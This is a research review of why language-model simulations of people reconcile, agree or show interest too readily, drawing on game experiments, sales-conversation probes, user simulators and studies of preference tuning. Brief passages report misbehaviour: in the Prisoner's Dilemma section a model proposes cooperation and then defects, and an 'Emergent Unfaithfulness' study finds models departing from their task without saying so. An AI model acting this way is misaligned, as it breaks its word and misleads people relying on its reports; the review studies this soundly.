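Real apologies often fail these questions too. Lewicki gave an F to Roger Goodell, the head of America's National Football League, for his apology to Colin Kaepernick, a player who had knelt during the national anthem to protest against racial injustice. The apology came at least four years late and barely addressed Kaepernick himself. The sign that a dialogue reconciles too easily is therefore complete forgiveness of a weak apology, not the weak apology alone.

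### What models do after they apologise

In a written scene, whoever writes the next page decides whether Karim changes. Researchers can observe what follows an apology more directly when models have to make a choice after it. In ordinary conversations, for example, a chatbot that apologises to a user who disagrees with it can either keep or drop the disputed claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models kept the claim in 58.7% of replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't, so an apology was only a slight sign that the model had given way.

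Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of their experiment, the players receive these penalties, and lower is better:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 each | Player 10, partner 0 |
| Player defects | Player 0, partner 10 | 6 each |

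A player always gets fewer penalty points by defecting. If the partner cooperates, defecting gives the player 0 points instead of 2, and if the partner defects, 6 instead of 10. But if both defect, each gets 6 points instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of these, the harsh version, also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

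The study tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each paired with another copy of itself. To test every outcome equally often, the researchers told the copies how the previous round had ended instead of having them play it. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, both copies chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

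In some trials, the researchers gave the models only the latest outcome, and in others they added a memory of the round before, including who had apologised. The study produced 8,640 game records, counting ten repetitions of every combination and a second experiment that allowed compensation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude and Mistral were less discriminating. In the harsh version, Claude sometimes apologised after both sides had cooperated. Mistral nearly always apologised after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 of these trials without memory, both copies apologised and then both defected. With memory, the pair went on to cooperate in 103 of 480 trials, almost always when the remembered round had been cooperative.

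Apologies from the side at fault also had mixed results. After defecting alone and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated in about 96% of cases, but its partner did so in only 66%. Gemini cooperated in 99% and its partner in only 46%, while Mistral cooperated in 48% and its partner in 21%. After both sides had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (49%) than if it hadn't (94%).

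Claude's apologies came closest to the usual idea of an apology. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. Whether it apologised depended partly on the remembered round. It apologised in about 70% of cases when both copies had apologised in that round, but in only 23% when it alone had.

The reasons the models gave were also poor predictors of whether a pair would cooperate. When a copy had defected alone and chose "repair trust" as its reason, about 74% of Claude's pairs then cooperated, compared with 23% of Mistral's.

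Some of the mismatch may arise because the models sometimes confused the prompts' labels, Option A for defection and Option B for cooperation. In one exchange, Claude apologised and proposed that both sides "cooperate with OptionA". Both then chose Option A, which looks like a broken promise only to someone who knows from the penalties that Option A meant defection. In another, Claude proposed Option B and then chose Option A, which is harder to explain as confusion.

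### Apologies with compensation

In the second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. If it had defected alone, for instance, its penalty was 0 and its partner's was 10, so transferring five points would leave them even. Such a transfer resembles the costly apologies that Ohtsubo and Watanabe studied, except that the points had no later use. The prompt described a repeated game, but the game ended after the next choice.

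All four models apologised in every trial in which they had defected alone. The table shows how often they added a transfer and what followed when they did.

| | Apologies with a transfer | Average transfer | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
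| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results seem to favour adding a transfer to an apology. In the 22 trials where it apologised without a transfer, it then cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18 of them. Claude's results suggest the opposite, since both sides cooperated after three of its 14 apologies with a transfer and nine of its 16 without one. Mistral made a transfer every time, and its partner cooperated once.

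These comparisons can't show that a payment caused cooperation or prevented it, because the models chose when to apologise and when to pay. Whatever led Gemini to offer points in eight trials may also have affected how those trials ended. The groups are also small, and a model might respond differently to a partner that isn't a copy of itself.

Across the second experiment, copies whose partner had exploited them defected in the next round in 59 of 60 trials for Mistral, 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and two for GPT-5.5. Most of these models can therefore withhold cooperation after a wrong, even though the side at fault usually said sorry. But choosing between two options to avoid penalty points is very different from writing a quarrel, where one model may supply both the offence and the forgiveness, so the game can't show whether any of the four would have Ruth refuse.

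It does show that, in these models, a conciliatory sentence is separate from a repaired relationship. Someone checking a generated dialogue should therefore record separately whether Karim apologised, whether Ruth accepted, and, if the story goes on long enough, whether the rent arrived in July.

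## Testing whether a simulated speaker gives way too soon

Suppose Ruth brings up the rent. A real Karim answers, "Did you count the gas bill I paid in March?", while a simulated Karim apologises. The conversations then diverge because Ruth has a different reply to answer in each. If the simulated pair make up sooner, comparing the finished dialogues won't show whether Karim gave way too easily or Ruth made it easy for him.

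A teacher-forced probe, which Chen used with the matchmaking service's customers, avoids this by replacing one real turn at a time with a simulated one, then returning to the real conversation. The name comes from a way of training models to predict each word from the correct preceding text instead of from their own earlier predictions.

*Real or Robotic?* (2024) ran a short version of this test. It gave models a user's first message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had them write the user's next message. Chen went further into each conversation and also used a record of who eventually paid.

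### How the probe works

Chen's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose points in a real conversation. Chen used the customer's messages 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, leaving out the greeting.
2. Give the simulator everything said before that point, with a profile of the customer, and ask for the next message.
3. Have one judge label both the simulated message and the real one.
4. Group the conversations by how they really ended, and compare the groups.

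The customers were parents looking for a spouse for an adult child. An LLM judge placed each message at one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). At one point a real parent wrote "Busy", which the judge labelled resisting. The simulated parent asked "How much?", which the judge labelled considering.

The difference between the two numbers is the depth bias:

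D = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message.

In that example D is 3. Chen averaged D within each conversation, since messages from one conversation resemble each other and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The contrast between the groups is then

Δ = average D of non-buyers − average D of buyers.

Here is an invented example with four customers and two probes each:

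| Customer | Real stages | Simulated stages | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, didn't buy | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Bo, didn't buy | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| Chun, bought | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0 |
| Dai, bought | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 0.5 |

The non-buyers average 1.0 and the buyers 0.25, so Δ is 0.75. The simulator makes customers too keen, especially those who aren't going to buy.

Both messages follow the same history, so an unusually charming sales agent can't account for the difference between them. Using the same judge for both removes another source of error. If the judge scores every message after a price quote one stage too high, both scores are off by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels the mistake.

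Subtracting the buyers' average also cancels any bias that is the same for everyone. If the simulator made all four customers one stage keener, every average would rise by 1 and Δ would still be 0.75. The contrast alone could therefore mislead someone studying easy reconciliation, so the average bias matters too. A simulator that made every Karim apologise too soon, whatever his circumstances, could have a contrast of zero.

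Neither subtraction removes a judge's errors about style. Real customers can be curt, and a judge might mistake curtness for resistance. If non-buyers are curter than buyers, that mistake would create a contrast even if the simulator got their intentions right. Chen had DeepSeek, a model from another family, relabel 150 conversations, and the contrast grew slightly. But both models could misread a curt reply like "Busy" in the same way, and Chen had no human labels to check them against.

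### Results from the sales conversations

Of the 2,790 conversations in Chen's data, 793 led to payment. Chen cut those off at the payment so that later messages about the service wouldn't reveal the outcome. Chen probed 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers.

With a simulator based on Claude, the average bias was +0.09 for buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 0.38. It divides the gap between the two averages by the spread among conversations, and a value this size means that the groups overlapped a good deal. A DeepSeek simulator gave almost the same result. The Claude simulator's messages were distributed as follows:

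| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Chen also sorted 595 of the probes by what the sales agent had just done. After a pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed up the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 5% and 4%. An agent tested on simulated customers would therefore seem better at pitching than it was. Simulated customers resisted less often when the agent pushed to close the sale (10.7% against 18.9%), but that result barely passed the usual threshold for significance and was one of twelve comparisons.

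To reduce the bias, Chen revised the prompt to explain that real parents aren't always cooperative and to allow the simulator to stall, change the subject or be impatient. The average bias across the sample fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the contrast barely changed (d went from 0.38 to 0.34), because the simulator had become too resistant with buyers (−0.19) and was still slightly too keen with non-buyers (+0.10). Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning who should be, and that a prompt can't fix this.

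### Why a perfect simulator would also show a contrast

Chen's conclusion depends on a perfect simulator having a contrast of zero, and it generally wouldn't. Imagine 100 customers whose conversations have been identical so far. Fifty now write "Busy" and never buy, and fifty ask "How much?" and later pay. A perfect simulator can't tell which customers will buy, so it would write each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. That looks 1.5 stages too keen compared with the real non-buyers, who are at 0, and 1.5 stages too reluctant compared with the buyers, who are at 3. The contrast is therefore 3, ten times what Chen found, although nothing is wrong with the simulator.

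Forecasters have the same problem. Judging forecasts only on cases selected by their outcome favours forecasts biased towards those outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) compared the best possible forecast of some random numbers with one that was always 2.5 too high. Over all cases, the best forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the biased one 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the smaller error, 1.16 against 1.35.

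Chen argues that the simulator doesn't lack information, because it sees the same conversation as the customer. But the customer also knows how much money they have, what their spouse thinks, and how annoying the last three messages were. These affect both how they reply and whether they pay.

The revised prompt's result therefore has another explanation, because even a perfect simulator would look too keen with non-buyers and too reluctant with buyers. Non-buyers made up 72% of all the conversations, so the weighted average of the two biases is about +0.02. The remaining contrast between buyers and non-buyers is only weak evidence that the prompt failed, though the near-zero average doesn't prove that it worked, since a simulator that resisted at random could also average zero.

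The contrast grew from 0.05 at the earliest probes to 0.71 at the latest. Chen interprets this as a failure that builds up as real customers lose interest, but the contrast would also grow if later messages revealed the decision more often, as they probably do.

Two of Chen's results don't have this weakness. With the same weighting, the original simulator's bias averages about +0.31, whereas a perfect simulator's would be close to zero. The result for pitches also avoids the problem, because the pitch came before the customer's reply. So the simulated customers were too interested, especially after a pitch, but it is uncertain how much worse this was for people who were going to leave.

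*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A tester could generate twenty replies at each point in the real dialogues, collect the points where the simulated speaker resists in about 30% of the replies, and check whether about 30% of the real people also resisted at those points.

### Pushing back when the chatbot disagrees

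Another safe way to sort the probes is by what the other speaker has just done. Huang did this in the pushback study from the first section, comparing challenges to a user's beliefs with endorsements of them at 1,777 points in WildChat where both the real user and the simulator replied. The central measure, the stance gap, is

(simulated pushback after challenges − after endorsements) − (real pushback after challenges − after endorsements).

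For the main simulator, based on GPT-6 Luna, that is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points. Other simulators came closer to real users:

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 |
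| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 |

The Claude results come from only 200 conversations, so their gaps are less certain. Still, every simulator except Haiku objected more often than people did.

Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. When another model judged the chatbot's challenge to be correct, Luna pushed back 21% of the time, close to the real users' 19%. When the judge considered the challenge incorrect, Luna pushed back 49% of the time, compared with 24% for real users. Luna also disputed 58% of the chatbot's endorsements that the judge considered incorrect, which often meant arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

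A simulated Karim might likewise respond more to the state of the accounts than to being accused, which real people often resent even when the accusation is fair. But Luna objected more than people did when the chatbot was wrong, and didn't give in more readily when a challenge was correct. The study therefore doesn't explain why a Karim who owes the money would confess at once.

Huang tried two remedies. Adding real users' replies to the prompt brought the overall amount of pushback closer to the human level, but Luna still objected about equally after challenges and endorsements. The other remedy was a prompt instructing Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew and to react to whether the chatbot agreed with the user.

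In 360 conversations, the second prompt raised the difference between challenges and endorsements to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users. Nearly all of the improvement came from endorsements of incorrect beliefs, where pushback fell from 57% to 41%. Pushback after incorrect challenges hardly changed, from 54% to 52%. Luna had become less likely to correct its own character but was still checking the chatbot's facts. The prompt had also told Luna directly to pay attention to agreement, so the change may have come from that instruction and not from any limit on its knowledge.

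The labels leave some doubt about the size of the stance gap. After 21% of challenges, Luna said something like "I meant ...", as if the chatbot had misunderstood. Huang's main analysis didn't count these replies as pushback. A language model that read 40 of them classed about half as insisting on the same point in different words. Counting that share as pushback would reduce the gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them would eliminate it. One of the two alternative judges that Huang tried also found almost no gap.

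### Silence and complete conversations

Chen's title says that simulated customers never walk away, but the probes couldn't fully test that. Each probe was at a point where the real customer had replied. When a customer read the last message and didn't answer, there was no real reply to compare with a simulated one.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, directly tested whether models can predict when a user will leave. They took 735 WildChat conversations in which the user gave up after eight exchanges, and after each exchange asked a model whether the user would continue. GPT 5.4 predicted that the user would leave in only 26% of the conversations, and chose the right moment in 3.9%. Gemini 3 Flash predicted that the user would leave in 59%, and chose the right moment in 10.7%.

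The researchers also altered a smaller model's internal activity to make it behave more like a user. The share of conversations it left rose from 48% to 67%, but its timing did not improve, and it never picked the right moment more than 5.9% of the time. At the strongest setting, it often left after the first exchange.

Probes also can't show how a conversation would end if the simulator kept going. Chen expected a simulator's excess interest to build up over a complete conversation, but Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, did not find this consistently. (This is a third team with a first author named Chen.) They had simulated customers hold whole conversations with a company's sales assistant and counted how many gave their contact details. In the matching real conversations, 51% of customers did.

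Among general-purpose models given only a prompt, the figure ranged from 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Most were well below the human rate. Yet people who compared some of these conversations with real ones found the simulated customers too cooperative. Evidently, a simulated customer can be pleasant and still refuse to give a phone number. A simulator trained on real conversations reached 50.5%, and its decision matched the real customer's 79% of the time.

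### Running the probe on real quarrels

Buying a matchmaking service is very different from forgiving someone. A customer can disappear without consequences, whereas Ruth will see Karim in the kitchen tomorrow. Staying in a sales conversation usually signals some interest, but people stay in quarrels because they are furious. Even for sales, Chen found evidence that simulated customers show too much interest, not that they agree too soon.

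In both situations, though, a simulator has to represent someone whose willingness may be falling while the other person is still trying. A simulated parent who answers a pitch with "How much?" when the real one wrote "No need" makes the same kind of mistake as a simulated Ruth who answers a third apology as warmly as the first. Chen's results make it plausible that simulators make this mistake in quarrels too, but only a probe on real quarrels could measure it.

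Such a probe would need different labels. A simple scale might have five points: attacking or leaving (0), refusing (1), questioning (2), conceding part (3) and accepting everything (4). People should label at least a sample without knowing which turns are real. Rewriting all the turns in the same plain wording first could reduce the problem of style, but might remove some of the anger.

The tester should choose which points in the conversation to test before reading the ending, for example every turn after an apology or a demand for money. Some should be points where the real person never answered, and the simulator should be allowed to stay silent. The main comparison would be between groups of points that differ in what has already happened, such as whether the apology is the first or the third. Each speaker should be tested separately, since one may confess too soon while the other forgives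 at a normal rate.

De Kock and Vlachos (2021) already provide some of the data in *I Beg to Differ*. They collected 7,425 disputes between Wikipedia editors and identified 201 that went to mediation. The rest weren't necessarily settled, because an editor may just have given up. When De Kock and Vlachos read 35 of the disputes, their judgment of whether the disagreement was constructive matched the label in 25.

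Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, have already simulated replies in real arguments on Change My View, a Reddit forum, aiming to warn of personal attacks without raising false alarms. At each tense moment, a model wrote ten possible replies, and if at least eight were calm, the system held off on a warning. When it did, a second model's estimate of the tension fell in 83.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% after tense moments in general. The simulated replies therefore gave some indication of which arguments would cool down, though they could still have been calmer than real replies on average.

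Even so, predictions of which discussions would end in an attack were only 71% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. An argument's history only partly predicts how it ends, so sorting these probes by outcome would create the same false contrast as in the sales data.

*Predicting couple therapy outcomes based on speech acoustic features* (Nasir, Baucom and colleagues, 2017) uses recordings that may be the closest match to Ruth and Karim. In them, 134 distressed couples discussed serious problems in their marriages with no therapist in the room. Experts rated each spouse for blame, withdrawal, acceptance and 30 other qualities, and researchers assessed many of the relationships again after 26 weeks and two years. The ratings cover whole discussions, so someone would still have to label the individual turns. The couples were also in therapy between the first recording and the later assessments,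 which makes it harder to connect what they said with how their relationships turned out.

None of these collections records whether a particular promise was kept. For the flatmates, the ideal record would include every message, including those nobody answered, what each flatmate knew about the money, and the bank statement for July. It would also have to be private or recent, because a model may have seen public arguments on Reddit or Wikipedia during training.

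The tester would then need to let the simulator finish some of the quarrels, because small differences at each turn can add up. If real speakers had a 10% chance of giving way at each turn and simulated ones had a 20% chance, 47% of the real speakers and 74% of the simulated ones would have given way within six turns.

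## Causes in how the models are trained

If a simulated person gives way more readily than a real one would, the cause could be the text the model first learned from or the later training stages that make it polite and harmless. These stages happen one after another, so comparing the model before and after each one should, in principle, show which one causes the problem.

### What people leave out of writing

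People usually write about a quarrel to tell someone how it turned out. If two people arguing about rent just stop mentioning it, neither has much to write about. A model's training text therefore probably contains far more quarrels with a conclusion than without one, although most of the dinner-table arguments Vuchinich studied had none.

Chat transcripts contain even less about why people leave. Naous, Laban and colleagues point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that people typically stop using a chatbot without giving a reason. To train a model to imitate chatbot users, including when a user leaves, the researchers had to add an artificial marker at the end of each conversation.

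Training text also contains more promises than evidence of whether people kept them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that most of the dialogue available for training is short or consists of delayed replies. People write a lot about what they intend to do, but they often do something different. A model could be trained on thousands of messages like Karim's offer to set up a standing order, but on few bank statements showing whether the payments were made.

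This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The closest measurement concerns jobs. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, counted how often books in Google's collection mention different occupations. Professionals made up 52.2% of the mentions but 10.4% of the world's workers, while farm workers and labourers made up 1.7% of the mentions and 40.2% of the workers. When language models invented characters, between 26.6% and 62.2% were professionals, depending on the model. So writing can misrepresent life badly, and models can produce a similar distortion, but the study did not measure how quarrels end.

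The text that models are trained on also can't easily explain why their endings are happier than human writers'. Tian and colleagues compared GPT-4's versions of film plots with human summaries and found that plots in which fortunes steadily decline were much rarer in GPT-4's versions. A model that only reproduced its training text should have written more of them.

### Before and after tuning

If the pre-training text were the main cause, base models, which have only been through pre-training, should reconcile their characters about as easily as the finished versions do. No one seems to have tested this on quarrels, but several studies have compared the two versions in other kinds of conversation.

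Kang and colleagues had seven pairs of open models write a person's next message in real conversations, as in Chen's probes, and measured how closely the results resembled what people had written. On a scale where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and chatbot conversations, while their tuned versions scored substantially lower.

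In another test, one speaker had a list of private wishes for a day out, and the other opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person replied that they were fine, and the base model's reply was the same. The tuned model's reply mentioned being in town for the day and wanting COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Messages contained an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes when written by tuned models, compared with 0.9 when written by people and 0.9 to 1.2 when written by base models. Karim similarly explains his shame and withdrawal before Ruth has asked about them.

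Part of that gap comes from wording, because tuned models tended to repeat their list word for word, which made the wishes easier for the labelling model to spot. The two versions also received different prompts, since a base model continues a transcript while a tuned one needs instructions. Kang and colleagues found a small difference in the order in which speakers asked, informed and answered. Over sequences of three turns, tuning moved one Mistral model slightly further from people (a divergence of 0.346, up from 0.330) and a Qwen3 model further still (0.389, up from 0.331), but a Qwen2.5 model slightly closer (0.321, down from 0.325).

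In a smaller experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), the base model also came closer to real users. On a writing task, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B diverged from real users by 0.557, and the tuned version by 0.609. The experiment compared only one pair of models.

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tuned models leave out people's worse qualities. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where every child is above average. They also report that tuning typically raises a model's perplexity on Reddit conversations by 50% to 100%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the increase means that tuned models are worse at predicting these conversations, but it doesn't show that they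 expected something nicer.

Naous and colleagues got the opposite result with two Llama models. When they measured perplexity on real users' messages to chatbots, the larger base model scored 40.9 and its tuned version 36.3, while the smaller pair scored 53.5 and 20.8. The prompt format may explain the disagreement, because base models have had less training on the format that chatbots use. But when Naous and colleagues trained both versions to imitate users, the ones that started as base models predicted real messages better. The earlier tuning had apparently made the user's role harder to learn.

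Surveys measure niceness more directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models answer survey questions as particular kinds of people and compared the answers with those of real respondents. The models' answers were slightly kinder and more socially approved. To find the cause, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes. Tuning increased the bias at four of them.

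That is fairly direct evidence that tuning adds benevolence, at least in one family of models. But the lean was strongest on questions about social approval and avoiding harm. The category that sounds closest to Ruth's quick forgiveness, emotional softening, showed no clear shift. The evidence also comes from a questionnaire, which gives the respondent nobody to reconcile with.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

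"Tuning" covers several stages, and preference tuning is the one that researchers most often blame. Suppose raters read two versions of the flatmates' quarrel, and 60% of them prefer the one in which Ruth and Karim make up. The odds in favour of making up are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Preference tuning then makes the language model more likely to write that version. To stop the model from changing too much, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

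new odds of making up = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

With β = 1, a model whose characters reconciled half the time would have them reconcile 60% of the time after training, matching the share of raters who preferred the happier version. With β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the same model's characters would reconcile 98% of the time. Even if only 52% of raters preferred the happier version, training with β = 0.1 would raise the figure from 50% to 69%.

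Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and raters judge much more than the ending, so these numbers can't predict what a particular model will do. They do show that a mild preference for reconciliation can be enough to make a model write it nearly every time. Raters also usually judge one answer at a time or compare a few, and a rater who sees only one quarrel can't mark it down for ending the same way as the model's others.

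*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relays an anecdote about an extreme case from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever opening the model received, its story eventually arrived at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Perhaps the program that scored sentiment classified weddings as positive with higher confidence than other happy events.

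The story is second-hand and includes no measurements. The model was also rewarded for cheerful text, whereas raters usually judge whether an answer is good. The story illustrates what can go wrong when a model is trained for one pleasant quality with too little restraint, but it can't show that ordinary preference tuning affects quarrels in the same way.

The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the repetitive answers of another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, but Janus later learned that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way. According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), text-davinci-002 was more repetitive than a model that did go through RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, so raters' tastes can enter through the choice of examples, before any reward model is involved.

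*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates the training stages more carefully, for a related fault in which a model departs from its task without saying so. It tests models on paired items, one confirming a claim and one opposing it, and measures how much less faithful they are on one kind than the other. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points among tuned models. It was at most 6 points in two models trained only to imitate example answers, and consistently larger after RLHF or direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

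This comparison is some of the best available evidence that preference tuning adds its own distortion. But the two models with the smallest gaps also had no explicit safety training, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of preference tuning from those of training for harmlessness. In addition, the tasks weren't dialogues.

Preference tuning may affect what a model expects of people as well as how it writes. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024), models forecast how conversations would turn out. On average, GPT-4 underestimated the probability of bad emotional outcomes, such as a personal attack or a refusal to donate to charity, by about 11%, and Llama-2-chat 70B by about 6%. The researchers suspected preference tuning, but they reported no test that isolated the cause, and smaller models didn't necessarily show the same bias.

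### Cheerful chatrooms

The study by Bian and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to connect raters' tastes with the tone of generated conversations. They set up chatrooms in which every participant was a language model with a social role, such as a teacher or an engineer, and the models took turns in a fixed order to discuss a given topic. They used eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For comparison, they used two collections of chats between paid volunteers, who either discussed subjects such as sport and politics or got to know each other while playing a character.

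One program scored how positive or negative each message was, and another counted words by category. The models' messages were significantly more positive than people's, although people used more emotional words overall. The models' messages also contained fewer words of disagreement and negation, which is more surprising given that many of their topics came from debates.

Successive messages in the models' conversations were also more alike than in human chats, and a topic from the first message influenced the conversation for longer. In one example, somebody mentions a park, and the others keep talking about picnics and relaxing there. In a quarrel written this way, Karim would not change the subject to the broken boiler.

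The researchers then varied the size of the group from two participants to 32, using only Llama 3.1 8B. Above five participants, the tone became steadily more positive as the group grew. Bian and colleagues suggest that agreeable messages led to even more agreeable replies. Larger human groups might also be more polite, but the study didn't include human chats of different sizes for comparison.

A possible cause appears in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two large collections of answers that raters had compared. In both, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones, and the gap was larger in PRISM. Preferred answers also stayed closer to the wording of the question, which might help explain why the chatrooms stuck to one topic.

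This correlation fits the mechanism above but does not establish it. The collections contain almost 650,000 answers, so even a tiny difference in tone would be statistically significant. Raters may also have rejected some answers for reasons other than tone. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would probably score as less positive than a useful reply, but people would dislike it because it is unhelpful. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice, once on the original preferences and once on pairs matched for tone, and compare the resulting chatrooms.

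Two of the eight models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were also less positive than the rest. Their developers had trained them to reason at length before answering. In one of the two comparisons with human chats, o3 was no more positive than people. Both models were trained differently from the others in several ways, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their chatrooms had no tension. Nobody owed anyone money or needed to win anything. When models had something to win, as in the jersey dispute, a program scored them as angrier than people. The chatrooms are therefore good evidence of a positive tone when nothing is at stake, but weak evidence about what happens when something is, such as the £2,400 Ruth wants.

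### Training for harmlessness

Developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, and a convincing quarrel may require someone to behave badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play good and bad characters, using a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It contains 800 characters from novels, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character's profile and a scene to continue in character. An LLM judge then deducted points whenever the character acted inconsistently.

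The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put themselves first but aren't malicious. For a quarrel about rent, that drop matters more than the result for villains, because Karim doesn't need to be cruel to say that his bank has frozen his account when he has spent the money on a holiday.

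Models lost the most points when portraying traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king. In the original, she tries to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 kept the scene as a battle of wits and did much better. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage deceptive language more than ordinary aggression.

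If so, a model might write a confession or a quarrel in place of a plausible lie. That would help explain how the same training could produce both Karim's instant apology and the angry speakers in the jersey dispute, but nobody has tested this.

Models played egoists much worse than paragons, even though egoists were slightly more common in the collection from which the benchmark came (27.5% of characters, compared with 23.6%). Villains were rare, at 2.6%, but if other fiction has a similar mix, the main drop can't be explained by models having read less about such characters. A more serious weakness is that the test included no base models, because subtle manipulation may be hard for any model to write. The judge may also have been stricter with complicated characters.

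Li and colleagues found a similar limit in their surveys. They rewrote the respondents' profiles to describe antisocial, selfish people and gave them to three models. On questions about helping others, avoiding harm and seeking social approval, the models' answers were still at least as benevolent as the average real person's. On some other questions, their answers could fall below that average. A prompt that describes Karim as "selfish" may therefore only make him about as benevolent as an average person.

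The two studies found different effects from switching on reasoning. In Li and colleagues' study, the answers of three models moved closer to people's. In Yi and colleagues' study of seven models, the average score for playing villains fell from 2.59 to 2.57, and the average for egoists fell from 2.74 to 2.69. Reasoning may make a model less likely to give the approved answer without making it better at playing devious characters.

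### A comforting tone in the wrong place

Ruth and Karim also sound as if they are trying to comfort each other. Many users want comfort from a chatbot, but a comforting style can make a serious problem sound small. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) compared the highest-ranked human reply to each Reddit post in its sample with a reply generated by a Llama model. It classed posts about grief and stress as severe concerns, and posts about relationships and general advice as mild ones.

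Annotators found that 15.4% of the model's replies to severe concerns, and 7.0% of the human ones, used positivity to dismiss the person's problem, for example by telling them to stop overthinking and move on. The model also minimised severe concerns with generic advice somewhat more often than people did (33.0% of replies against 26.8%), but people did this far more often than the model when the concerns were mild (56.8% against 19.4%).

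The model adjusted less than people did to how serious the problem was, and in the wrong direction, but it wasn't more dismissive in general. A quarrel between flatmates is closer to the mild posts, where the model looked better than the humans. But if Ruth now faced eviction, generic reassurance would be badly out of place.

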